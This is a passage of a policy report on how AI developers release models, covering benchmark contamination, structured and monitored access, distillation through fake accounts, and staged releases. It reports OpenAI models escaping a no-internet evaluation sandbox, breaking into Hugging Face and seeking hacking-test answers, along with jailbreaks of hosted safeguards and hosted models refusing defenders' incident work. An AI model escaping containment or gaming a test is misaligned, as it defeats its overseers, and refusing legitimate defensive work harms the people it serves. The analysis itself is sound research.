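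Twelve of the 21 bugs were recognised by at least one model. The strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found ten of those twelve (83%) and five of the other nine (56%). The older Claude Opus 4.5 recalled none of the bugs, yet it also did better on the twelve, finding four of them (33%) and one of the nine (11%). The twelve were therefore probably easier to find as well as better known, and memory explains only part of the gap in Mythos 5.2's results. The percentages are rough because there are so few bugs. The same comparison on several hundred bugs would show how far publication inflates scores.

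A test can also produce dangerous knowledge. During this test, the models found 316 other bugs in old versions of the programs, 127 of them apparently new to the maintainers. Publishing the complete test records would have revealed those bugs too. In biology, a test's questions and answers about unwritten laboratory skills could serve as a study guide for the people the test is meant to guard against.

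A sensible compromise is to publish the method, the scoring code and a few harmless examples, and keep the remaining questions with a trusted tester. The tester could publish a hash of the hidden questions in advance, to prove later that nobody had changed them. The drawback of hiding questions is that outsiders can't look for bad ones while the test is in use.

Outside testers also have no way to confirm that the hosted model they tested is the one customers get. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a tool for proving mathematically that a particular model generated a particular reply. Anthropic's team and its university and industry collaborators published the program, two checkers and the underlying proofs, but no model weights. To check a reply, a customer needs only its proof and a small file that identifies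 the model, so a company could prove which model it is running while keeping the weights secret.

In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta, generating text with proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as generating it normally. If customers could pick one reply in a thousand to check after receiving it, the proofs would add about 7% to the company's normal computing. The developers don't promise that the paper, the formal proof and the running code all match, so somebody still has to check that by hand. An attacker gains very little from FlashProve, so its release is one of the easier ones to justify.

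### Safety research

Researchers disagree about whether safety research also speeds up AI progress overall. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could help engineers understand why a model makes mistakes and build a better one. Alignment methods, which train a model to do what people intend, also make it easier to sell. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to teach models goals that are hard to write down, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.

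People who favour publishing reply that companies had strong reasons to make chatbots follow instructions and would soon have found a way. They think the research brought ChatGPT forward only slightly and gave everyone a method for making models safer. Critics think even a short acceleration matters if it sets off a race. The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened without the research, which nobody can observe.

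Computer-checked proof is a newer example. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that models learn by trial and error to write proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and that companies now want to use the same approach to remove bugs from software. A better way to train models to prove software safe would probably make them better at mathematics too.

Suppose developers will build a dangerous system in 36 months, and researchers need 48 months to learn how to control it, a shortfall of 12 months. If publishing a finding saves safety researchers six months and brings the system forward by two, the shortfall falls to eight months. If it saves them two months and brings the system forward by six, the shortfall rises to 16. Publication reduces the shortfall whenever it saves more time on safety than on capabilities. But lawmakers and people who repair old software don't work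 any faster because of an interpretability paper, so they have less time to prepare if it brings the system forward. A finding that helps safety only slightly more than capabilities could therefore still do harm.

Cottier favoured slowing diffusion in general but supporting some research, mainly on alignment, outside the leading laboratories. He also wanted more scrutiny of those laboratories, to reduce the danger of having only a few leaders. He did not estimate how much alignment research would speed up capabilities.

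Sharing a method only with selected safety groups would limit the spillover, but it would also exclude newcomers and critics. Experiments could narrow the disagreement over whether to publish a particular method. One team would train small models with and without it and compare the compute needed to reach the same score. Another would plant faults in models and measure how much faster people found them using the method. If the method greatly sped up the search for faults but didn't reduce training compute, that would be a good reason to publish it. The results might not hold for much larger models.

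### Two safety tools that look easy to share

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the models take the policy and the text as input, then output a verdict and their reasoning. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is not given the rule behind the labels, so it has to be retrained when the rule changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and revise it the same day.

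The recipient has to supply the policy and connect the model's verdicts to its own moderation system, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes. Hardware is less of an obstacle, since TechInformed reports that the smaller model fits on a chip with 16 gigabytes of memory. Small platforms with no labelled data are the most likely to benefit. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a non-profit that builds shared safety tools so that small platforms don't have to build their own from scratch.

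The models work moderately well. On OpenAI's internal test, the larger one scored 46.3% against 43.2% for GPT-5, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. An answer counts only if the model judges a text correctly under every policy, so its accuracy on each policy is higher than its score. If there were ten policies and the mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean about 93% accuracy on each. On a public test of chatbot conversations, both models did slightly worse than GPT-5 and Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based them.

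OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than the models, so for some platforms a labelled dataset would be more useful. The models are also slow and take a lot of computing to run on all content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its own tool examines, but in some recent launches safety reasoning still took as much as 16% of all computing.

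Releasing the weights lets a spammer test messages privately until one passes, although the platform can keep its policy secret. A government could also write a policy that flags criticism of its leaders. The ordinary gpt-oss models were already available and could do both, though more crudely, so the marginal risk looks small.

There is much less evidence about the benefit. A model's accuracy on a test doesn't show that platforms using it remove more harmful posts, or fewer harmless ones. A platform could find out by using the model on a random half of its posts and having people check a sample from each half.

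The other tool is a set of mathematical proofs about existing software. In October 2026 Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) says the project is needed because AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so the usual defences are no longer enough.

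The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a mathematical statement that the program won't crash and wrote a proof, which another program, Rocq, checked. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that the proofs cover 239 points where data enters the libraries and total about 180 million lines, with a typical proof taking some 600,000. The proofs cover every input up to 64 megabytes, while fuzzing can try only some, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, wrote repairs and proved the repaired versions.

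Someone with the proofs, code and checker can confirm the result without trusting Claude or Anthropic. An attacker learns little from a proof that a certain attack can't work. Details of the bugs found along the way are more dangerous to publish, so the bugs need to be reported privately and fixed first. If maintainers act on these reports as slowly as they have on Anthropic's others, much of the benefit will be delayed.

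The guarantee is also limited to single-threaded programs that are compiled for RISC-V, a family of chips that few phones or servers use, and run in a simulated Linux system. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification (the statement of what the program should do). A library could be proven never to crash and still let the wrong person read a file. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technique but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

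Some experience supports these warnings. Inc. Russia reports that the software-testing company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. The same article describes an AI tool that verified the protocol of the messaging service Signal in half a day for under $500, a job that had previously taken three specialists five months.

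At that price, anyone with a good model can remake a lost or outdated proof, and a carefully reviewed specification becomes the scarcer thing to share. Researchers could measure how much protection the proofs give by counting the serious flaws found in the 123 libraries over the next two years and comparing them with those found in similar libraries that have no proofs. They should count crashes and other flaws separately, since the proofs rule out only some kinds of flaw.

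Both tools are probably worth sharing. The case is stronger for the proofs because they are of little use to an attacker. The table lists both tools alongside broader kinds of artifact.

| Artifact | Who probably gains most | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Groups with many chips and engineers | How soon rivals rediscover a withheld method, and how much AI can reconstruct from a partial account |
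| Large text datasets | Small groups that can't afford to build their own | Whether training on the owner's servers is practical and acceptable to users |
| Sensitive biological data and design tools | Biologists, including the few who would misuse them | How much the data improves dangerous abilities, and how much research the controls prevent |
| Training code and research tools | Small groups, or leading laboratories if the tool needs a strong model | How much time each kind of user saves |
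| Reports of software flaws | Maintainers with time to act, and attackers if repairs are late | How often attackers find the same flaw before users have the fix |
| Test questions | Independent testers, and developers whose models have learned the answers | How far publication inflates scores, and how much the questions teach an attacker |
| Interpretability and alignment methods | Safety researchers and commercial developers | How much time a method saves on safety and on capabilities |
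| gpt-oss-safeguard | Small platforms without labelled data | Whether platforms that use it make fewer moderation mistakes |
| Security proofs for libraries | Maintainers and users of the exact versions covered | Whether the libraries suffer fewer serious flaws afterwards |

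## Degrees of access and what the provider can still control

A developer can let people benefit from a model without publishing its weights. It can answer questions through a website, accept requests from other companies' programs, train custom versions on its own servers, or send the weights to a few trusted recipients. With each successive level, users can generally do more and the provider can control less. The table runs from internal use to full openness, where the developer publishes the weights, the training data and the code. "Update" means changing the copy people already use.

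| Level | Monitor | Limit | Update | Revoke | What outsiders can study or build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Yes, if the company watches its own systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only what they can learn from published results |
| Hosted chat | Yes | Yes, by user and topic | Yes | Yes | Study the answers, use them in their own work |
| Programming interface (API) | Yes, though an application may hide its users | Yes, including quotas | Yes | Yes | Build products, run thousands of tests |
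| Hosted fine-tuning | Yes, including the training examples | Yes, by rejecting examples | Yes, but custom versions may need retraining | Yes | Adapt the model, study how training changes it |
| Weights for vetted recipients | Only through audits or reports | By contract or licence key | Only if recipients install the new version | Barely, since copies are easy to hide | Examine the model's insides, change it, run it privately |
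| Open weights | No | Only by licence and removable safeguards | Only if users choose to | No | The same, for anyone with enough chips |
| Full openness | No | Only by licence and removable safeguards | Only if users choose to | No | Also retrain the model and trace its behaviour to the data |

The provider loses most of its control when the weights leave its servers. Vetting recipients works only if all of them keep the files to themselves, and a single copy of LLaMA leaked on 4chan defeated Meta's application process.

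The Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* compares kinds of risk across a similar range of access levels. It concludes that as access widens, malicious use becomes more likely, while the risk of reinforcing bias rises and falls. These are expert judgments from interviews, surveys and working groups, so they don't measure how much risk each extra level adds.

### Structured access

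The hosted levels are the main examples of structured access. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines this as a controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system, meant to prevent harmful uses while leaving safe ones available. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls limit who can use the system and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or screen out users who want a diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by altering or rebuilding the model, for instance by retraining it on medical text.

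Earlier advice to AI researchers was mostly about which information to publish and which to keep secret. Shevlane argues that secrecy is a poor way to control use, starting from the premise that a model is both a file and a tool. People can use the tool without seeing the file.

Another premise is that releasing more or less technical information can't allow the good uses while preventing the bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The model was useless without that code, but users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, which could still produce offensive replies. This premise is weaker if developers can remove a dangerous ability from the weights, as Hedlin hopes.

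Shevlane also assumes that developers will sometimes misjudge a model's effects, and that recipients may share what they receive. A provider that hosts the model can withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous, and can require users to log in.

Under its early rules for GPT-3, OpenAI allowed some uses, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and reviewed uncertain ones individually. A developer could build a narrow application, such as a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. The application would insert each user's question into a template with a few examples, including one where the chatbot declines to name a presidential candidate. OpenAI could see the templates, so in theory it could notice if the developer removed the restriction.

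Structured access is harder when the model runs on the user's own hardware. Researchers have encrypted weights so that a model works well only with a secret key, and have added weights that ruin the model's performance if anyone fine-tunes it. Shevlane calls local control an uphill struggle, but it may be the only option for something like a self-driving car, which can lose its internet connection. A developer could test these methods by releasing a harmless, protected modern language model and offering a prize to anyone who manages to fine-tune it.

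Hosting can also recover some of the benefits of openness. A safety researcher could upload a program that analyses the model's internal workings, and the provider could run it and return the results. Nobody knows how much detail a provider can return before a rival learns enough to rebuild the model. Shevlane suggests a shared hosting centre for laboratories that can't afford to run such a service, with experts who decide which users should get which capabilities.

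#### The objection about power

Structured access gives the provider power over everyone who relies on its model, and the provider may have a commercial interest in how it uses that power. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, as governments do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads this kind of power, because it lets each person use the technology as they like but gives nobody a say in how others use it. Some tools, such as handcuffs, mostly help people who are already powerful, because the police would still be the ones making arrests even if anyone could buy a pair.

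These replies are stronger as objections to the claim that openness is democratic than as a defence of hosting. Users of a hosted model have no say over it either, unless an outside body has real authority over the provider. People who can run a model themselves can at least leave a provider whose rules they dislike. A provider could test whether outside control changes anything by letting an independent board overrule its access decisions for a year and publishing how often the board did so.

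### Available and usable

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, had earlier described a gradient of release, running from fully closed systems to fully open ones. It covers which parts of a system a developer makes available, and to whom. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that this leaves out whether people can use what they receive. They divide usable access into three parts:

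- Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run the system.
- Technical usability covers things like a simple interface and software for fine-tuning.
- Utility is whether the system does what a particular user needs, for example in their language.

A closed model can be more usable than an open one. In early 2025, running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision took at least 11 Nvidia H100 chips, or 12 for its longest inputs, at about $25,000 each. At lower precision, it needed at least eight, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needed eight newer chips costing about $256,000. A student with no chips could use Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet for $3 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $15 per million output tokens.

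The recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 chips, more than five times as many as Llama required for its longest inputs. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, therefore counts effective access to such a model from the day an actor has both the weights and everything needed to run them. A large cloud company may have that on the day of release, while a school may never be able to run its own copy.

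The table's "no" for monitoring open weights applies to the original developer, but a company that hosts the model can still monitor its customers. Several hosts can offer the same model, though, and an attacker can choose the least careful one. A survey of what each host logs and blocks would show how much control remains in practice.

Usability also affects misuse. A good interface helps doctors and teachers who can't program, but Solaiman and colleagues point out that it also helps attackers who can't program. They mention applications built on image models that people have used to make sexual images of minors. Before those applications existed, mostly people with some technical skill could misuse the weights this way.

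### How monitored release works

In a monitored release, the provider lets people use a model, watches for misuse and responds to it. Anthropic's arrangements for its strongest models are a fairly detailed example.

The company first keeps a record of how its model is used. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that from 9 June 2026 the company would keep business customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days, including for customers who had previously paid for a service that stored nothing. Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 1% chance, 300 attempts succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A filter that examines each request separately would miss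 this pattern, but a search of the records would show that one person had sent all 300 versions.

Screening is mostly automated. Classifiers examine requests and answers, and can block an answer or flag an account. By default, none of Anthropic's staff can read the stored conversations. When the system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log that the reviewers can't alter records each review. The provider can then warn the customer, accept fewer requests from them or close the account.

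False alarms are a problem even with good classifiers, because misuse is rare. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the figure were 5%, one session in a thousand were a real attack, and the classifiers caught every attack, 98% of the interventions would still affect harmless sessions. Anthropic admitted it had set the safeguards cautiously and that they would catch some harmless requests.

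#### Privacy

Many businesses didn't want Anthropic to keep their data. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company dropped the requirement less than three months after introducing it, and that OpenAI had just announced its own way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automatic monitoring still checks the records, but the warnings go to the customer, whose own staff investigate.

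This works well when the customer is the victim, for example after a thief steals an employee's login. It works less well when the customer is doing the harm, since a criminal company would ignore the warning. The arrangement therefore depends on Anthropic choosing trustworthy customers. Customers including the payments company Stripe were testing it in November 2026. To compare it with ordinary retention, testers could run the same staged misuse campaigns under both systems, some from stolen accounts and some with the customer's cooperation, and record how many the monitoring stopped and how quickly.

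### One model under two sets of safeguards

A request to write an attack for a particular software flaw may come from someone repairing the software or from someone trying to break into it, and both may use the same words. A provider that sees only the words has to block both or help both. Identity-based access lets the provider base its answer on who is asking as well.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, are the clearest current example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme.

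Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes the difference in practice. Fable blocks most biology research and high-risk security tasks, such as writing attacks or testing a network by breaking into it. An older model answers these requests instead: Opus 5 for biology or Opus 4.8 for security. Unverified large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that searches code for flaws. Like the mathematics chatbot, this gives the customer a strong model for only one job.

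Anderljung and Hazell's Targetedness Ratio shows why verification can be worth the trouble. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attackers' requests and 50% of security researchers' requests, and that a blocked request matters equally to both groups. The ratio is 1.8. If verifying researchers means the filter blocks only 10% of their requests, the ratio rises to 9. Even if one attacker in twenty also gets verified, the ratio is still about 8.6.

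These invented figures treat all attackers as equally dangerous. The few who pass may be spies with a convincing front company, who could do far more damage than those who fail. Verification also shows who opened an account, not who is using it today or what they intend. A public record of how many applicants each programme rejects, and how often verified accounts later misuse the model, would help show whether verification keeps out the right people.

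#### Updating and withdrawing a hosted model

Anthropic has made several changes to Fable that it could not have made to downloaded weights. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write an attack. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

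Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. The Free Press Journal noted that the order took effect immediately. A provider can restrict access by identity only as precisely as the facts it has already checked allow. Anthropic apparently had no quick and reliable way to sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off everyone to comply with a rule about some users.

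The models returned on 1 July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable had a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by early August, Anthropic had cut Fable's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology.

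The cuts continued in November, when early testing found about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in security and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but the drop in blocks isn't evidence of that, because blocks would also fall if the classifiers missed more attacks. Outside testers could check this by trying the same set of attacks on both versions.

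The suspension shows the value and the danger of being able to revoke access. The government and Anthropic could stop everyone using a model they were worried about, which is impossible after an open release. But honest users, including some defenders, also lost the model and had no copy to fall back on. Shevlane wanted governments to be able to regulate access, partly so that developers wouldn't have all the power. Users who lost their model for nearly three weeks may feel that this only gave a second party the power to cut them off.

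### Copying a model through its answers

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities even if its provider keeps the weights secret. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fake accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Many companies legitimately distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but Anthropic's terms forbid rivals to distil Claude.

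According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), MiniMax had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies wanted to copy Claude's skills in coding, reasoning and using software tools. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces good training material. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place.

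Account limits are a weak defence. The sixteen million exchanges were spread over 24,000 accounts, or about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A strict quota would annoy many real customers, and a company could get around it by opening more accounts. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing and thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

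These are Anthropic's own conclusions, drawn from network addresses and other records that outsiders can't examine, although it says industry partners confirmed some of them. Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. According to Just Security, OpenAI had similarly accused DeepSeek employees, before a US congressional committee, of getting around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports, which it already supported.

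The evidence is good enough to reject the simple claim that a provider keeps control of a model's abilities by hosting it. It doesn't show how much the companies gained. A distiller gets a sample of the model's behaviour, and still needs its own base model, chips and engineers. Moonshot later released the weights of Kimi K3, so some of Claude's skill may have reached the public, but the February accusations can't establish this. Researchers could estimate the gain by training two copies of a model, one with 16 million Claude exchanges and one with the same amount of other good data, and comparing them on new tasks. They would need Anthropic's permission.

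Anthropic says techniques in Fable 5.2 have since reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, Help Net Security reports. Another feature stops customers from editing Claude's earlier messages to extract its reasoning. A 99% cut would reduce 16 million exchanges to 160,000, which is still about the size of the whole campaign Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. The usefulness of those exchanges would depend on how carefully the distiller chose its questions, which Anthropic's percentages don't measure.

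Blocking distillation also leaves an adversary's other routes open. In Commey's model, each route to a substitute has a constant annual rate of success, and the rates add. If an adversary's rate is 0.5 a year through a rival's open release, 0.3 through distillation and 0.15 through theft, the average wait is 1/0.95 years, or a little over a year. Stopping distillation completely would lengthen the wait to 1/0.65 years, or about a year and a half. The six extra months could be valuable, but the provider can't control what rivals publish by hosting its own model securely.

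### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hosted safeguards can also block the people they are meant to protect. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's servers. It got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine, then stole passwords and keys and spread to several internal systems. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, too many to read quickly by hand.

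Hugging Face's engineers first gave the log to leading hosted models. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the work required sending real attack commands and pieces of attack code, and that the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), citing the company's later account, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The engineers then used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the attack in hours. Running it on their own servers also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

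On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack during an evaluation. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but they exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to get online, then searched Hugging Face for the answers to a hacking test. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Internal use, the most restricted level in the table, therefore let OpenAI monitor the models but did not guarantee that anyone would notice in time. OpenAI could still revoke access, and it deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

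The incident gives supporters of open weights a real example of defenders who needed a model they could run themselves, but it is only one example, from a company with its own chips and many AI engineers. A small hospital under attack might not have been able to run GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's figures of hours and days compare AI with ordinary manual analysis, so they don't show how much time it lost to the refusals or how well an unrestricted hosted model would have done. And because the attacker was a closed company's own system, the incident can't show whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders.

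It also can't show that hosted safeguards are a mistake, and Hugging Face explicitly declined to draw that conclusion. It advised other companies to choose and test a capable model they could run on their own servers before an emergency. If the company had arranged verified access beforehand, that might have solved the problem of refusals, but the log would still have gone to an outside provider.

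A replay could answer some of these questions. Hugging Face could remove the credentials from its log and give it to several security teams, some with an ordinary hosted account, some with verified access to a model like Mythos, and some with an open-weight model on their own servers. The organisers would measure how long each team took to correctly reconstruct the attack. They should also ask a few testers to pose as defenders and submit a fake log to try to get working attack code, since a provider that helps everyone who claims to be under attack will help some attackers.

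## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model in steps and decides before each step whether to take it. That decision matters as much as the delay. If a company launches a model on Monday and has already promised to release the weights on Friday, it can't act on anything it learns in between without breaking its promise.

One purpose of staging is to learn about misuse while few people have the model. This works only if the early users behave somewhat like the later ones. Suppose 200 vetted companies use a model and none of them misuses it. A statistical rule of thumb, dividing three by the number of cases, gives 95% confidence that the misuse rate among such companies is below 1.5%. That estimate doesn't apply to criminals, who weren't given access.

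Staging can also give defenders time to fix serious flaws before attackers get a comparable model. To test whether it does, we can measure the share of serious flaws for which maintainers release a fix and users install it in that time. A large number of discovered flaws is not enough to show that defenders benefited.

Staged release also has a longer-term purpose, which is to let developers form shared norms about what to test and whom to tell before a release. If a competitor waited despite strong reasons to hurry, that would be good evidence that such norms had formed.

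| Release | What the developer held back | Wait | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Weights of the three larger versions | 264 days to the largest | Two students published their own copy before the end |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | The whole model, except for chosen defenders | About two months to a public model with safeguards | Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws shortly before |
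| Trusted Access for Cyber (2026) | Help with hacking tasks that ordinary users can't get | No end date | OpenAI made the restricted model more permissive in June |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Weights | 11 days | US evaluators found it better at hacking than earlier open-weight models |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Weights | About two weeks | Anthropic's researchers got round its safeguards with simple techniques |

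### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. Meanwhile OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research groups, which studied whether readers believed the model's articles, whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda, and whether software could recognise its output.

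This work showed that readers often found the model's text credible, and that a detector caught about 95% of the largest version's output, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone. It showed less about whether people would misuse the model. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but that may only mean that a 2019 text generator wasn't much use to propagandists.

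Two Brown University students published their replica of GPT-2 in August, so anyone could download a copy during the last two months that OpenAI withheld its own.

GPT-2's effect on release norms is hard to judge. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, as a hosted service and published no more language-model weights until gpt-oss in 2025. It also delayed gpt-oss for safety testing, and *Beyond the Binary* describes this as a possible precedent for testing open-weight models before release.

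### Project Glasswing

The early users of Mythos Preview could fix security flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) explain in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic expected other developers to match the model's hacking ability and wanted to give trusted defenders a head start. Project Glasswing began with twelve large technology partners and later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

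On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards against hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Glasswing members moved to Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions.

Defenders' best result by then was Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes, which automatic updates could carry to most users. The record for other open-source software is much weaker. By 22 May, 18 days before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. If both totals grew steadily between those dates, maintainers had patched roughly 400 of 3,700 reported flaws when GLM-5.3's weights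 appeared in late August.

These numbers are an imperfect measure of Glasswing. They include findings by other Claude models and leave out fixes the partners made to their own products. About 3,200 of the November reports went to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably false alarms. A patch also counts as soon as the maintainer releases it, even if few people have installed it.

By November, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Even if only half of the remaining candidates were real, some 14,000 flaws were still unreported. An attacker with a similar model could look for the same flaws without waiting for a reviewer.

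Anthropic was right that the head start would be short. GLM-5.3 arrived between four and five months after Mythos Preview, within the four to seven months AISI had estimated for hacking. On a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

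### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer hacking requests. It is more a permanent tier than a stage, because it doesn't lead towards public weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts such lasting registration, which Anthropic also uses, with Z.ai's temporary limits on GLM-5.3.

OpenAI can still change the tier in steps. In June 2026 it made its restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and more permissive, and the model then beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported. Because the model stays on OpenAI's servers, the company can keep learning from how people use it and reverse a step that goes badly. To compare the programme with Glasswing, outsiders would need the same figures for both, including the number of flaws that users reported,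 the number that maintainers fixed, and how long the fixes took.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot took eleven days to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which may have been an ordinary launch schedule. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in August that GLM-5.3 was, to the best of Wagner's knowledge, the first case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as a reason to delay open weights (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). If Wagner is right, Moonshot did not publicly cite safety in July. NIST later published an evaluation by CAISI, its AI centre, which put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader in hacking.

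Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after completing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Selected security partners used the model first. Z.ai admits in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". By the company's own figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding known flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but clearly worse at turning flaws into attacks (54.4% against 78.0%).

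Accounts differ on when the weights appeared. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology firm noze, which examined the files on 2 September, dates them to 25 August. The German site KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), written on 29 August, gives 28 August, the day another company's compressed copies also appeared. An upload can be dated earlier than its public release, so 28 August seems more likely. That would make the delay 14 days.

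#### What the two weeks achieved

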